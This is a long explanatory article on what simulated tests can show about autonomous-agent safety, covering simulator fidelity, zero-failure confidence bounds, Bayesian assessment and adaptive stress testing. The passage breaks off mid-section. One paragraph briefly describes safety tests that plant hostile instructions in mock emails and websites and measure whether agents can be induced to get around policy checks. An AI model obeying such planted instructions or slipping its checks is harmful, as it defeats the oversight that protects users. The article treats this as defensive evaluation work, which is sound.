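# What simulation evidence can establish about the safety of autonomous agents

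## What is a simulated safety test, and what can it be asked to show?

A simulated safety test runs an autonomous agent in a simulator, a program that models the agent's surroundings, and records whether the agent does anything unsafe under a written rule. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction, such as a warehouse robot, a driving system, or a language model that reads email and moves files. Developers test this way because physical trials are slow and expensive, and some would endanger people. They then often cite the number of runs completed without an unsafe action as evidence of safety.

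Suppose a language model directs a mobile robot arm that fetches objects in a room with people, and the arm strikes nobody in 1,000 simulated runs. How much that result shows about safety depends on what happened in those runs, so it helps to trace a single action through the whole simulation.

### From an instruction to a motor

Suppose someone tells a robot, "bring me the mug". The planner, here a language model, receives the instruction and the camera images and proposes an action, such as driving to the table at 1.2 metres per second and then reaching. The proposal goes to the guard, a software component between the planner and the execution of its actions, which can block, change or stop an action. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, lists five possible outcomes of such a check: authorize the action, modify it, block it,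 fall back to something safer such as a stop, or escalate to a human. A motion that passes goes to the controller, which converts it into a stream of commands for each wheel and joint. The motor drives turn those commands into current, and the motors turn the current into torque.

The guard's check can be plain arithmetic. Or works through the case of a warehouse robot whose stopping distance is

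d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay between perceiving and reacting, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the guard should not let the motion through as proposed.

Or uses the same example to show how this goes wrong. The aisle looks clear because the map is out of date or a pallet is hidden from view. The planner proposes a shortcut, a check of the instruction's wording finds nothing malicious, and the controller accepts the speed because it relies on the map. The arm with the mug could fail in the same way if somebody sat down after the last camera sweep. This failure could not occur in a simulator that gives the guard everyone's true position, so 1,000 clean runs there would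 not test for it.

### What counts as a failure

A scenario is one fully specified test situation. It sets where the furniture and the people are at the start and what happens next, such as a woman getting up after four seconds and crossing the room. A run is one complete execution of the agent in one scenario. A violation is an event that is unsafe under the test's written safety rule.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give these ideas a compact notation. Write x for everything in the environment that varies during a run, such as people's movements and sensor errors. The simulator turns x into a sequence of states f(x), and the safety rule ψ picks out the acceptable sequences. The failure rate is then

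P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

which is the probability that a run contains a violation when x follows a given probability distribution. That distribution is the scenario distribution, the rule that fixes how often each kind of situation comes up in the test.

A failure rate has no meaning until someone states the distribution of scenarios. Suppose the arm strikes a person in one of every 100 runs in which somebody reaches across its path, and never otherwise. If 1% of the developer's scenarios include such a reach, the failure rate is one in 10,000. If 20% do, the same arm has a failure rate of one in 500.

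The wording of the rule matters as much. "The arm strikes nobody" is a safety property in the sense Corso and colleagues use, a statement that some bad event will not occur. An arm that never moves satisfies this rule, and so does an arm that spills hot coffee on someone, because the rule covers only collisions.

### Kinds of simulator

Every simulator leaves out parts of the system it represents, and simulators differ mainly in what they omit. UN Regulation No. 171, an international rule on driver assistance, defines abstraction as selecting the essential aspects of a system and ignoring the rest. It adds that every abstraction rests on the assumption that the omissions do not significantly affect the tool's intended use.

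The survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) describes virtual environments for robot software that range from simple mocks to high-fidelity simulations. A rule-based state model is at the simple end. For the arm, it might hold entries such as "person in zone 2" and "gripper holds mug", plus a rule for what each action changes. It doesn't model forces and often doesn't model time. A developer can use it to check whether the guard blocks a reach into an occupied zone, but not whether the arm would have stopped in time.

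Testing agents that work through software requires simulating their tools more than their physical surroundings. A developer can replace a tool with a second language model, which writes a plausible reply when the agent issues a command to transfer money or delete records, without carrying out the command. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, covers this method along with "mock worlds" of synthetic websites and emails that contain planted secrets and hostile instructions. It recommends two sandboxes, one to measure whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and another to measure whether somebody can induce it to get around its policy checks. The language model doesn't run the real tool's code, so it leaves out the bugs, permissions and delays of a real database, and it may not keep records consistent between calls as a real database does.

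A physics engine computes motion by repeatedly using the positions, speeds and forces at one instant to work out the state a fraction of a second later. It can therefore calculate the speed and force of a collision with the arm. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* lists friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the remaining differences between such a simulation and reality. Motors also differ. *VIRAL* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, contrasts the idealized motors of simulation with real robot hands, which suffer from friction, play in the gears, throttling from heat and noisy sensors. *Enhancing Robustness in Robot-Environment Interactions through Passive Compliant Degrees of Freedom* (2026), a simulation-only study of a robot in contact with its surroundings, states that its model omits motor saturation, torque limits, sampling delay, force-sensor noise, gear play, friction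 and safety constraints. Readers can use this list to see which conclusions to withhold.

According to *MEbots* (2025), most robot simulators also leave out the computer that will eventually run the controller, and treat its reactions as instantaneous or subject to a fixed delay. In Or's example, removing the 0.25-second delay reduces the stopping distance from 0.95 to 0.65 metres. With 0.8 metres of clear floor, a motion that the guard should stop would then appear safe.

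In replay, the developer plays back a recording, such as one of a real drive, and observes what the system would have done, so there is no need to model people or scenery. Regulation No. 171 calls this open-loop testing because the system's actions don't affect the recording. In closed-loop testing, the simulated objects respond to the system. Replayed sensor data can be entirely real, but a pedestrian who stopped because the original car braked will stop again even if the system under test doesn't brake.

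Learned world models are meant to be both realistic and responsive to the robot's actions. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind built one for *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) by fine-tuning a video generator on footage of robots. It takes the current camera images and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates the frames that should follow from four camera views at once. The robot's control model uses those frames to choose its next motion, and the cycle repeats. A developer can edit a knife or a human hand into the scene without putting anybody near the robot, and without the months of work that a realistic-looking physics simulation can take. The team also considers soft objects and people hard to simulate in a physics engine. But the generator does not solve explicit equations for mass or friction. Any physics in the video comes from training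 data, and the team reports trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one clip, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. The runs lasted eight seconds, which is short for a task such as fetching a mug.

Finally, a hardware-in-the-loop test connects real control hardware to a simulated environment. *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025) describes a staged test in which the control program first ran in parallel on the simulation computer and the small onboard computer, and then the onboard computer's commands took over. Such a test can expose a command that the simulation accepts but the real motor cannot carry out. For the arm, it would include the real delay and drive electronics, but the people in the room would still be simulated.

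### Verification and validation

A simulator can run as designed and still omit something that matters, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. Balci (1998) describes verification as building the model right and validation as building the right model. Verifying the arm's simulator means checking that the program meets its specification, for example that it solves its equations of motion accurately. Validating it means checking that the model fits the world, for example that the simulated arm stops in the same distance as the real one.

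Verification and validation also apply to the agent. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) defines verification as comparing a program with its specification, and validation as comparing it with what people actually need. If the specification requires only that a robot arm strike nobody, an arm that spills the coffee can pass verification and still fail validation. "Verified in simulation" can therefore mean at least two things, neither of which is that the simulator resembles the room it represents.

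Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can establish the truth of a model of an open system, one whose relevant inputs and influences are never all known. They were writing about groundwater and nuclear waste, but thought the point probably held for many "artificial intelligence models" too. They argued that a match between prediction and observation does not prove a model, because a false model can make true predictions, and that errors can cancel without anyone noticing.

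Or's formula, without the safety margin, shows how easily that happens. The real robot, moving at 1.2 metres per second, stops in 0.75 metres. A simulator that left out the delay and had brakes that were too weak, at 0.96 m/s², would also give 0.75 metres. At half the speed, the real robot needs 0.26 metres and the simulated one 0.19. A developer who had compared them only at full speed would have validated a simulator that underestimates stopping distance near people, where the robot moves slowly.

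Oreskes and colleagues concluded that agreement with data only partly confirms a model, though more numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some people in the literature thought validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others thought a model could only ever be shown wrong. Much of this disagreement is about what "validation" means. Regulation No. 171 defines it as determining how accurate a model is for its intended uses, which is a much weaker standard than truth. Oreskes and colleagues also wanted modellers to show how closely a model matches what it represents and where that match is limited. Regulators have moved toward this approach. UN News (2026) reported that new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, and a proposed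 amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

### Four claims a test might support

The most modest claim a simulated test can support is that a failure exists, and one run is enough to show it. A recorded collision disproves the claim that the robot arm strikes nobody, even if every later run is clean. Someone still has to check that the agent was at fault. If an object suddenly appears in a generated video and the arm hits it, the run has exposed a defect in the video generator.

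A developer may instead want to show that design A fails less often than design B, although A may still be dangerous. This takes many runs of both, preferably in the same scenarios so that neither is tested under easier conditions. A finite number of runs can support the comparison at a stated confidence. The simulator's absolute failure rates need not be right, because an error that adds about as many collisions to A as to B doesn't change which design has fewer. But an error that favours one design can change the result. For example, a simulator that omits reaction delay favours whichever arm moves faster.

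Buyers and regulators usually need a stronger claim, that the failure rate is below a specified number. A finite set of runs can also support this claim if the developer draws the scenarios independently from a stated distribution and accepts a stated risk of being wrong. If no run fails, the results then give an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the runs. This bound shrinks as more runs finish without a failure, but it never reaches zero.

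Sampling cannot prove that no violation can occur unless it covers every case. Corso and colleagues note that proving the absence of failures by running a black-box system may take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of samples. Pezzè and Young call testing every case a "proof by cases" and regard it as perfectly legitimate but rarely feasible. Their example, a program that adds two 32-bit integers, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at one per nanosecond. A rule-based model of the arm with a few thousand states is small enough to test exhaustively, but a model of a room in which people can stand anywhere is too large. Formal verification can instead prove mathematically that a property holds for all executions, though Corso and colleagues say it often has difficulty scaling to large problems. Both methods give a guarantee about the model, which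 applies to the real room only as far as the model matches it.

### From the runs to the room

Suppose the developer claims that the arm's failure rate is below some number. For a hospital to rely on that claim, three inferences have to hold.

The 1,000 runs have to represent all the scenarios the simulator could draw. How well they do is a statistical question, and more runs help as long as they are new. Running one scenario a thousand times with the same random draws gives a single observation.

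The scenarios the simulator can draw must also represent the conditions of use. If the developer simulated only adults who walk at a steady pace, but toddlers visit the ward, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions tested and the conditions of use. More runs from the same distribution don't remove that difference. Suppose one real errand in a hundred involves a situation the simulator never draws, and the arm strikes someone in one out of fifty of those. The real failure rate is then at least one in 5,000, even after a million simulated runs without a failure.

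The simulated arm also has to behave like the physical one. Even when the same people make the same movements, looseness in the gears, glare on a camera lens or a late reaction can turn a near miss in the simulator into a collision with the physical arm. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between an agent's results in a simulator and its results on the physical system in matched situations. Measuring it requires a physical machine.

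Actuator limits are a kind of protection that depends much less on this chain. They cap speed, force, torque, position or power, and the drive or motor circuit enforces them regardless of the command it receives. Engineers can test them by sending the drive bad commands and measuring what the motor does, without predicting what the language model will propose.

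## How safe is an agent that never failed in simulation?

A robot arm that struck nobody in 1,000 simulated runs may still be an arm that sometimes strikes people, because an agent that fails rarely will often get through 1,000 runs without failing. If each run has probability p of containing a violation, and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

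(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a failure rate above this bound would complete n runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. When n is large, the bound is very close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

Nine runs without a violation give a 95% upper confidence bound of 28% on the probability of a violation per run, and a thousand give a bound of 0.30%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million runs without a violation.

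If the hospital sends the arm on 200 errands a day, a failure rate of 0.30% means it would strike someone 0.6 times a day, or about four times a week. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't rule out four strikes a week from 1,000 clean runs.

The 95% means that a developer who always calculates the bound this way will state one that is too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular arm fails in less than 0.30% of runs. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption, made before the test, about how likely different failure rates are for the arm.

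Recent work applies the same formula to different kinds of agents. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives upper bounds on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 robot trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, finds that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough for a 5% bound at 90% confidence (at 95%, it would take 59). For language models, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a bound of 0.57% after 520 adversarial prompts with no harmful answer.

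Kaur also calculates how far a clean record should shift the odds between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. The arm's 1,000 clean runs are strong evidence against the higher rate when failures are common, reducing the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 150. When failures are very rare, the same runs are almost no evidence, and the odds of one in a million against one in two million fall by only 0.05%.

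### The Wilson interval

Some developers report a Wilson interval instead, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. It uses the normal approximation, in which the observed share of failures should lie within z standard errors of the true rate p, and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With no failures the observed share is zero, so the largest rate that passes satisfies

p = z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p = z²/(n + z²)

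With the usual z of 1.96, the upper end for 1,000 clean runs is 0.38%, while the exact formula gives 0.30%. Most of the difference comes from the convention of using a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. With 0.025 in place of 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.37%. The remaining difference comes from the normal approximation, which fits a symmetrical curve to a count that cannot go below zero.

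| Clean runs | 3/n | Exact, one-sided | Wilson, one-sided (z = 1.645) | Exact, two-sided | Wilson, two-sided (z = 1.96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 28% | 23% | 34% | 30% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.27% | 0.37% | 0.38% |

The one-sided Wilson figure is slightly too optimistic. An arm with a failure rate of 0.27% would complete 1,000 runs without a strike 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% the developer meant to allow. These differences are minor compared with the problems below, but a reader comparing two safety reports should check that both use the same convention.

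### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula treats every run as a fresh, independent draw. Suppose the developer wrote 50 scenarios and made 20 versions of each by shifting the mug or dimming the lights. If all 20 versions of a scenario always end the same way, the developer has 50 observations and the upper bound is 5.8%. The truth usually lies somewhere between 50 and 1,000. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped data:

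effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the arm's 1,000 runs to about 345, with a bound of about 0.9%. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 95 runs and a bound of about 3%. Unfortunately, a record with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, since all the outcomes are identical whatever the correlation is. The developer has to argue for a value from the way the scenarios were made.

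Near-duplicate runs can still be informative, though. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a small change in input can sharply change how software behaves, so success on one input doesn't guarantee success on similar ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) reports that driving agents can manage a complex intersection and then fail in a simpler scenario. Moving the mug by a centimetre may therefore reveal something new, but it shouldn't count as a whole new run.

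Successive trials can also be dependent. *Physical AI* mentions shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes in robot trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this dependence by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a run fails given that the previous run failed.

All the runs must also come from one version of the agent. A new language model, a reworded prompt or a different gripper creates an agent with its own failure rate, so the count of failure-free runs restarts at zero. This holds even when the change repairs a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards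 without a failure.

Restarting the count after each change can also mislead. Suppose a developer tests a version until it strikes someone, changes it, and starts again, repeating this until one version completes 1,000 clean runs. If the changes achieve nothing and every version fails in 0.30% of runs, each still has a 5% chance of passing. By the fourteenth version, the chance that at least one has passed is over half. The developer should therefore report the failed attempts along with the clean record.

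The result also depends on the program that decides whether a violation occurred. If the arm's collision checker misses half of all strikes, 1,000 runs without a recorded strike give an upper bound of 0.60%. A developer can test the checker by staging collisions. If it catches 100 out of 100, the same formula gives a miss rate below 3%, provided the staged collisions resemble accidental ones. Detectors are harder to check when a violation depends on meaning, such as whether an agent's email disclosed something confidential. Sifakis contrasts such judgments, which often depend on human interpretation, with numerical tests such as whether a measured temperature is below a limit.

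Finally, the scenarios must come up as often in the test as they do in use. A developer who tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in use must weight the results to correct for this, a method called importance sampling. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Each simulated errand may start in a tidy room with a correct map, while the real arm starts each errand with whatever the last one left behind. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for an agent that might complete a dangerous task in several steps. Its example is a task with four milestones and an agent that fails all ten tries at each milestone, starting from a prepared state. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record can support a claim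 that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

### The classic results on very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this arithmetic long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would run for an expected 1.14 million years before a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

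They also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six programs, they calculated how long testers would need to find the last bug that had to be fixed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the trend continued perfectly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian route, in which an assessor starts with a probability distribution over the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

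t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours is one half. At 200 errands a day, the arm's 1,000 runs without a strike correspond to five days of work, so an assessor with no other evidence should put the probability of a strike within the next five days at one half.

Littlewood and Strigini defend targets as strict as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. At that rate, a system still has roughly a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

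*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, makes the best-known version of this argument, about cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

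That is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion miles. Less severe events are more common, so testing for them takes less driving. For reported injuries, the failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles, or two months of driving.

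### Can cheap simulated runs supply the numbers?

All of these results depend on how long a test takes, and simulation can shorten that time. Three million real errands at 200 a day would take the arm 41 years. If a simulated errand takes one minute of computing, 1,000 computers can run three million of them in 50 hours.

Butler and Finelli considered faster testing and estimated the expected time to the first failure as about RKt/P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the rate at which the system receives inputs in use, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. A flight controller receives ten inputs a second, so testing at 0.1 seconds per input saves no time. On the same terms, a system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing, and one that receives one a day would need 1.3 years. They thought such cases were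 of little practical use, because slow systems usually need more computing per input and somebody has to check each output. An arm that does 200 errands a day is closer to their slow case than to a flight controller, and developers can now run many simulations at once. For a target of one in a million, test time is no longer a serious obstacle.

But the 3 million runs measure the failure rate of the simulated arm. The physical arm is subject to a weaker limit:

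real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + probability that a physical run contains a violation when its simulated counterpart does not

More simulated runs lower only the first term. To estimate the second, the developer has to run paired tests, with each scenario run once in the simulator and once on the physical arm. If 300 pairs show no such mismatch, the second term could still be as high as 1%, by the same 3/n rule. 300 physical runs without a strike would have given the same 1% bound without a simulator.

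Counting clean runs in a simulator therefore doesn't remove the obstacle that Butler and Finelli described, because the developer must still show that the simulator is accurate. For a one-in-a-million target, the simulator would have to miss fewer than one real strike in a million errands, and no feasible number of paired tests can show that it does. A developer who wants to rely on the 3 million runs needs another reason to trust the simulator, such as separate measurements of braking, sensing and human movement.

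Kalra and Paddock listed simulation among the methods that could supplement road testing, but expected uncertainty to remain. Sifakis is more critical of how manufacturers use it. He writes that simulated mileage alone has little value as safety evidence, and that manufacturers must explain how the miles correspond to real driving and which situations they covered.

### Starting from prior evidence

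So far we have assumed that nobody knew anything about the arm before the first run. In practice, the developer may have proofs about parts of the software, tests of the brakes, and years of experience with similar arms. The Bayesian reply to the classic results is that this evidence should count and can reduce the number of clean runs needed.

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, the probability distribution that describes what they believe about the failure rate before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied this method to the RAND question, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concluded that relatively high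 prior confidence in a vehicle could reduce the required failure-free testing to a feasible amount.

How much the prior helps is easy to work out when there are no failures. Suppose the assessor begins with confidence a that the failure rate is no higher than some small value ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than b, which is larger. The worst prior puts probability a exactly at ε and the rest just above b. In this case, a theorem from Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reduces to a confidence after n clean runs of

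a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Let b be one in a million and ε one in 10 million. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the probability of failure per run is at most ε needs about 830,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that it is at most b. An assessor who starts out 80% confident needs 1.7 million, and one who starts out 50% confident needs 3.3 million, which is more than the 3 million required with no prior.

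To save two million runs, the assessor must already be 90% sure of a claim ten times stronger than the one under test. Salako and Muhammad suggest supporting such beliefs with earlier test results, the rigour of development, experience with comparable systems, and formal methods for eliciting expert judgment. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such support could be very strong. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next product is 11/12, or 92%, which would meet the 90% requirement for the arm. But to count as a success, an earlier product must really have had a failure rate below one in 10 million, and the developer would have had just as much trouble showing that.

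The same method can give partial credit for runs made before a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle tested in winter and then used in summer, with an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, but the prior beliefs limit how much confidence any amount of winter driving can add. The paper leaves updates to the system itself for later work, so its result doesn't yet cover an arm with a new language model.

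A single failure can undo much of the confidence gained from clean runs. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If an assessor assumes only that the monitor's total failure rate is above some tiny minimum, that assumption allows the belief that a good monitor never raises false alarms. One false alarm then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of clean runs restores it. If the assessor could instead justify a minimum rate for each kind of error separately, a finite number of further clean runs would restore confidence.

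## What does a search for failures in simulation establish?

One recorded strike is enough to show that the simulated arm can fail, so developers also search for strikes directly. In falsification, a program repeatedly changes the conditions of a simulated run, using earlier results to choose conditions more likely to cause a violation. If it finds no violation, either none exists or the search missed one.

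A search that finds no failures is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a failure that existed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot arm has a serious fault. If a search that finds such faults 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability drops to 9%. If the search finds them only 20% of the time, it drops to 44%. Developers seldom know how often their search would find such a fault. They can plant known faults and count how many the search finds, but that only measures how well it finds similar faults.

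The failures that a search finds also need checking, because the agent may not be responsible for them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from driving research. Analysts reviewed 192 accidents produced by a tool named AV-Fuzzer and blamed 151 of them on other simulated vehicles. With another method, other vehicles were responsible for all 1,109 accidents. The number of failures can also be misleading. A tool named DoppelTest produced 52 accidents, but only four were distinct, and the rest differed from them only in irrelevant details.

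### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any agent will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. If someone dives into the arm's path from 30 centimetres away, the arm will hit them however good its software is. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely failure.

Their method treats the search as a game between the tested system and an adversary, a second program that controls chance events. At each time step the adversary chooses a disturbance x, which can be anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. A probability model supplies p(x | s), the probability of that disturbance in the current state s. The tested system reacts, the simulator moves to the next state, and the adversary receives a reward:

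log p(x | s) at each step before the end

R, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure

−d if the run ends without one, where d measures how close it came to failing

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the steps of a likely sequence earn more total reward than those of an unlikely one. If the bonus R is large enough, any failure scores higher than any clean run. The adversary therefore learns to cause a failure first, and then to cause it in the most probable way.

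Suppose the robot arm strikes a person who reaches across its path just as the camera loses sight of their hand. The reach has a probability of one in 1,000 and the camera failure one in 100, so their natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, which add up to −11.5. The arm also strikes anyone who lunges at it, but a lunge has a probability of one in a million, or a logarithm of −13.8. The search will rank the first failure higher, and that failure is also the more urgent one to fix.

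Lee and colleagues' adversary uses Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried. In each run, it follows branches that scored well or that it has rarely visited, adds a new branch, finishes with random disturbances, and updates the scores. At the end of the search, it returns the sequence with the highest score. The method doesn't require access to the tested system's internals, so the developer can treat the arm's planner and guard as a single black box.

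Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near-collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow, and had 2,000 attempts at each encounter. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In one of the 18, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then obeyed an instruction to climb.

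The 18% doesn't measure how often the system would fail in ordinary flight, because the adversary chose the pilots' worst moves. When other researchers simulated almost six million ordinary encounters with a later version, about 1.7 in every 10,000 led to a near-collision. Some of the failures the adversary found also relied on very unusual flying, such as a sudden dive towards an aircraft passing below. Lee and colleagues thought these cases were even rarer than their model predicted, because it left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. The method finds the most likely failure according to the simulator's probabilities, which may be wrong.

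In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a reason to suspect that a search can miss failures. An adversary that earns rewards for likely disturbances may learn to choose only likely ones and never reach a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer tried a different search algorithm on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. It found failures in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods had found none, so a developer who had used only those methods would have reported no failures.

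A search can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the adversary when only one of them failed. Across 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. This agrees with larger studies based on random sampling, which found ACAS X safer. But the adversary didn't draw scenarios at their natural frequency, so 39 to 28 isn't the ratio of the two systems' failure rates.

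### Estimating a failure rate from dangerous scenarios

A developer can't infer the failure rate from even the most likely failure, because thousands of less likely failures may have a higher combined probability. Importance sampling can estimate the rate from a test that oversamples dangerous situations, because it weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Write F(x) = 1 if the agent fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

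P(fail) = Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x)

The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each failure counts with weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The developer can therefore draw n scenarios from q and calculate

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ)

Suppose the arm's true failure rate is one in 100,000, and the test makes failures happen in 10% of runs. If every failing run has a weight of 1/10,000, the expected estimate is 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000, as it should be. In 1,000 runs the developer expects about 100 failures. The relative standard error is

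√((1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 9.5%

Plain sampling would need about 11 million runs to reach the same 9.5%, because it would have to produce just as many informative failures at a rate of one in 100,000.

In practice, the weights differ from one failure to another, and these differences can hide a serious error. Suppose the arm also strikes people who trip and fall in front of it, which happens in one ordinary run in 20,000. The developer didn't think of falls, and the test concentrates so heavily on reaching hands that a fall occurs in only one test run in a million. The true failure rate is six in 100,000. But 1,000 test runs have only a 0.1% chance of including a fall, so the developer will almost certainly report a rate of about one in 100,000, with an error of about 9.5%. The developer calculates that error from the failures that occurred in the test, so it doesn't reflect the missing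 falls.

The estimate is still statistically "unbiased", meaning right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. In about one repetition in a thousand, a fall would occur and its weight of 50 would push the estimate up to 5%, which is far too high. These rare overestimates balance all the underestimates. If the test never included falls, the estimate would be biased and would stay too low however many runs the developer added.

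As a precaution, the developer can draw some runs, say 10%, from the ordinary distribution. No failure can then have a weight above 10, so a single fall can't distort the result as much. The developer would still need about 510,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Importance sampling also loses its advantage when no run fails. With the 10% mixture, 1,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.30% on the failure rate in the test, but an unseen kind of failure could be ten times as common in ordinary use as in the test. The upper bound for ordinary use is therefore 3%, the same as the 100 ordinary runs in the mixture would give alone. The 11,000-fold saving in the example depends on having already found the failures that matter.

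### Dense reinforcement learning for driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) published the best-known application of this idea to driving, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, in *Nature*. They simulated ordinary traffic based on recorded driving, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. The other vehicles kept driving normally. They rewarded the network for making the crash-rate estimate less variable, rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

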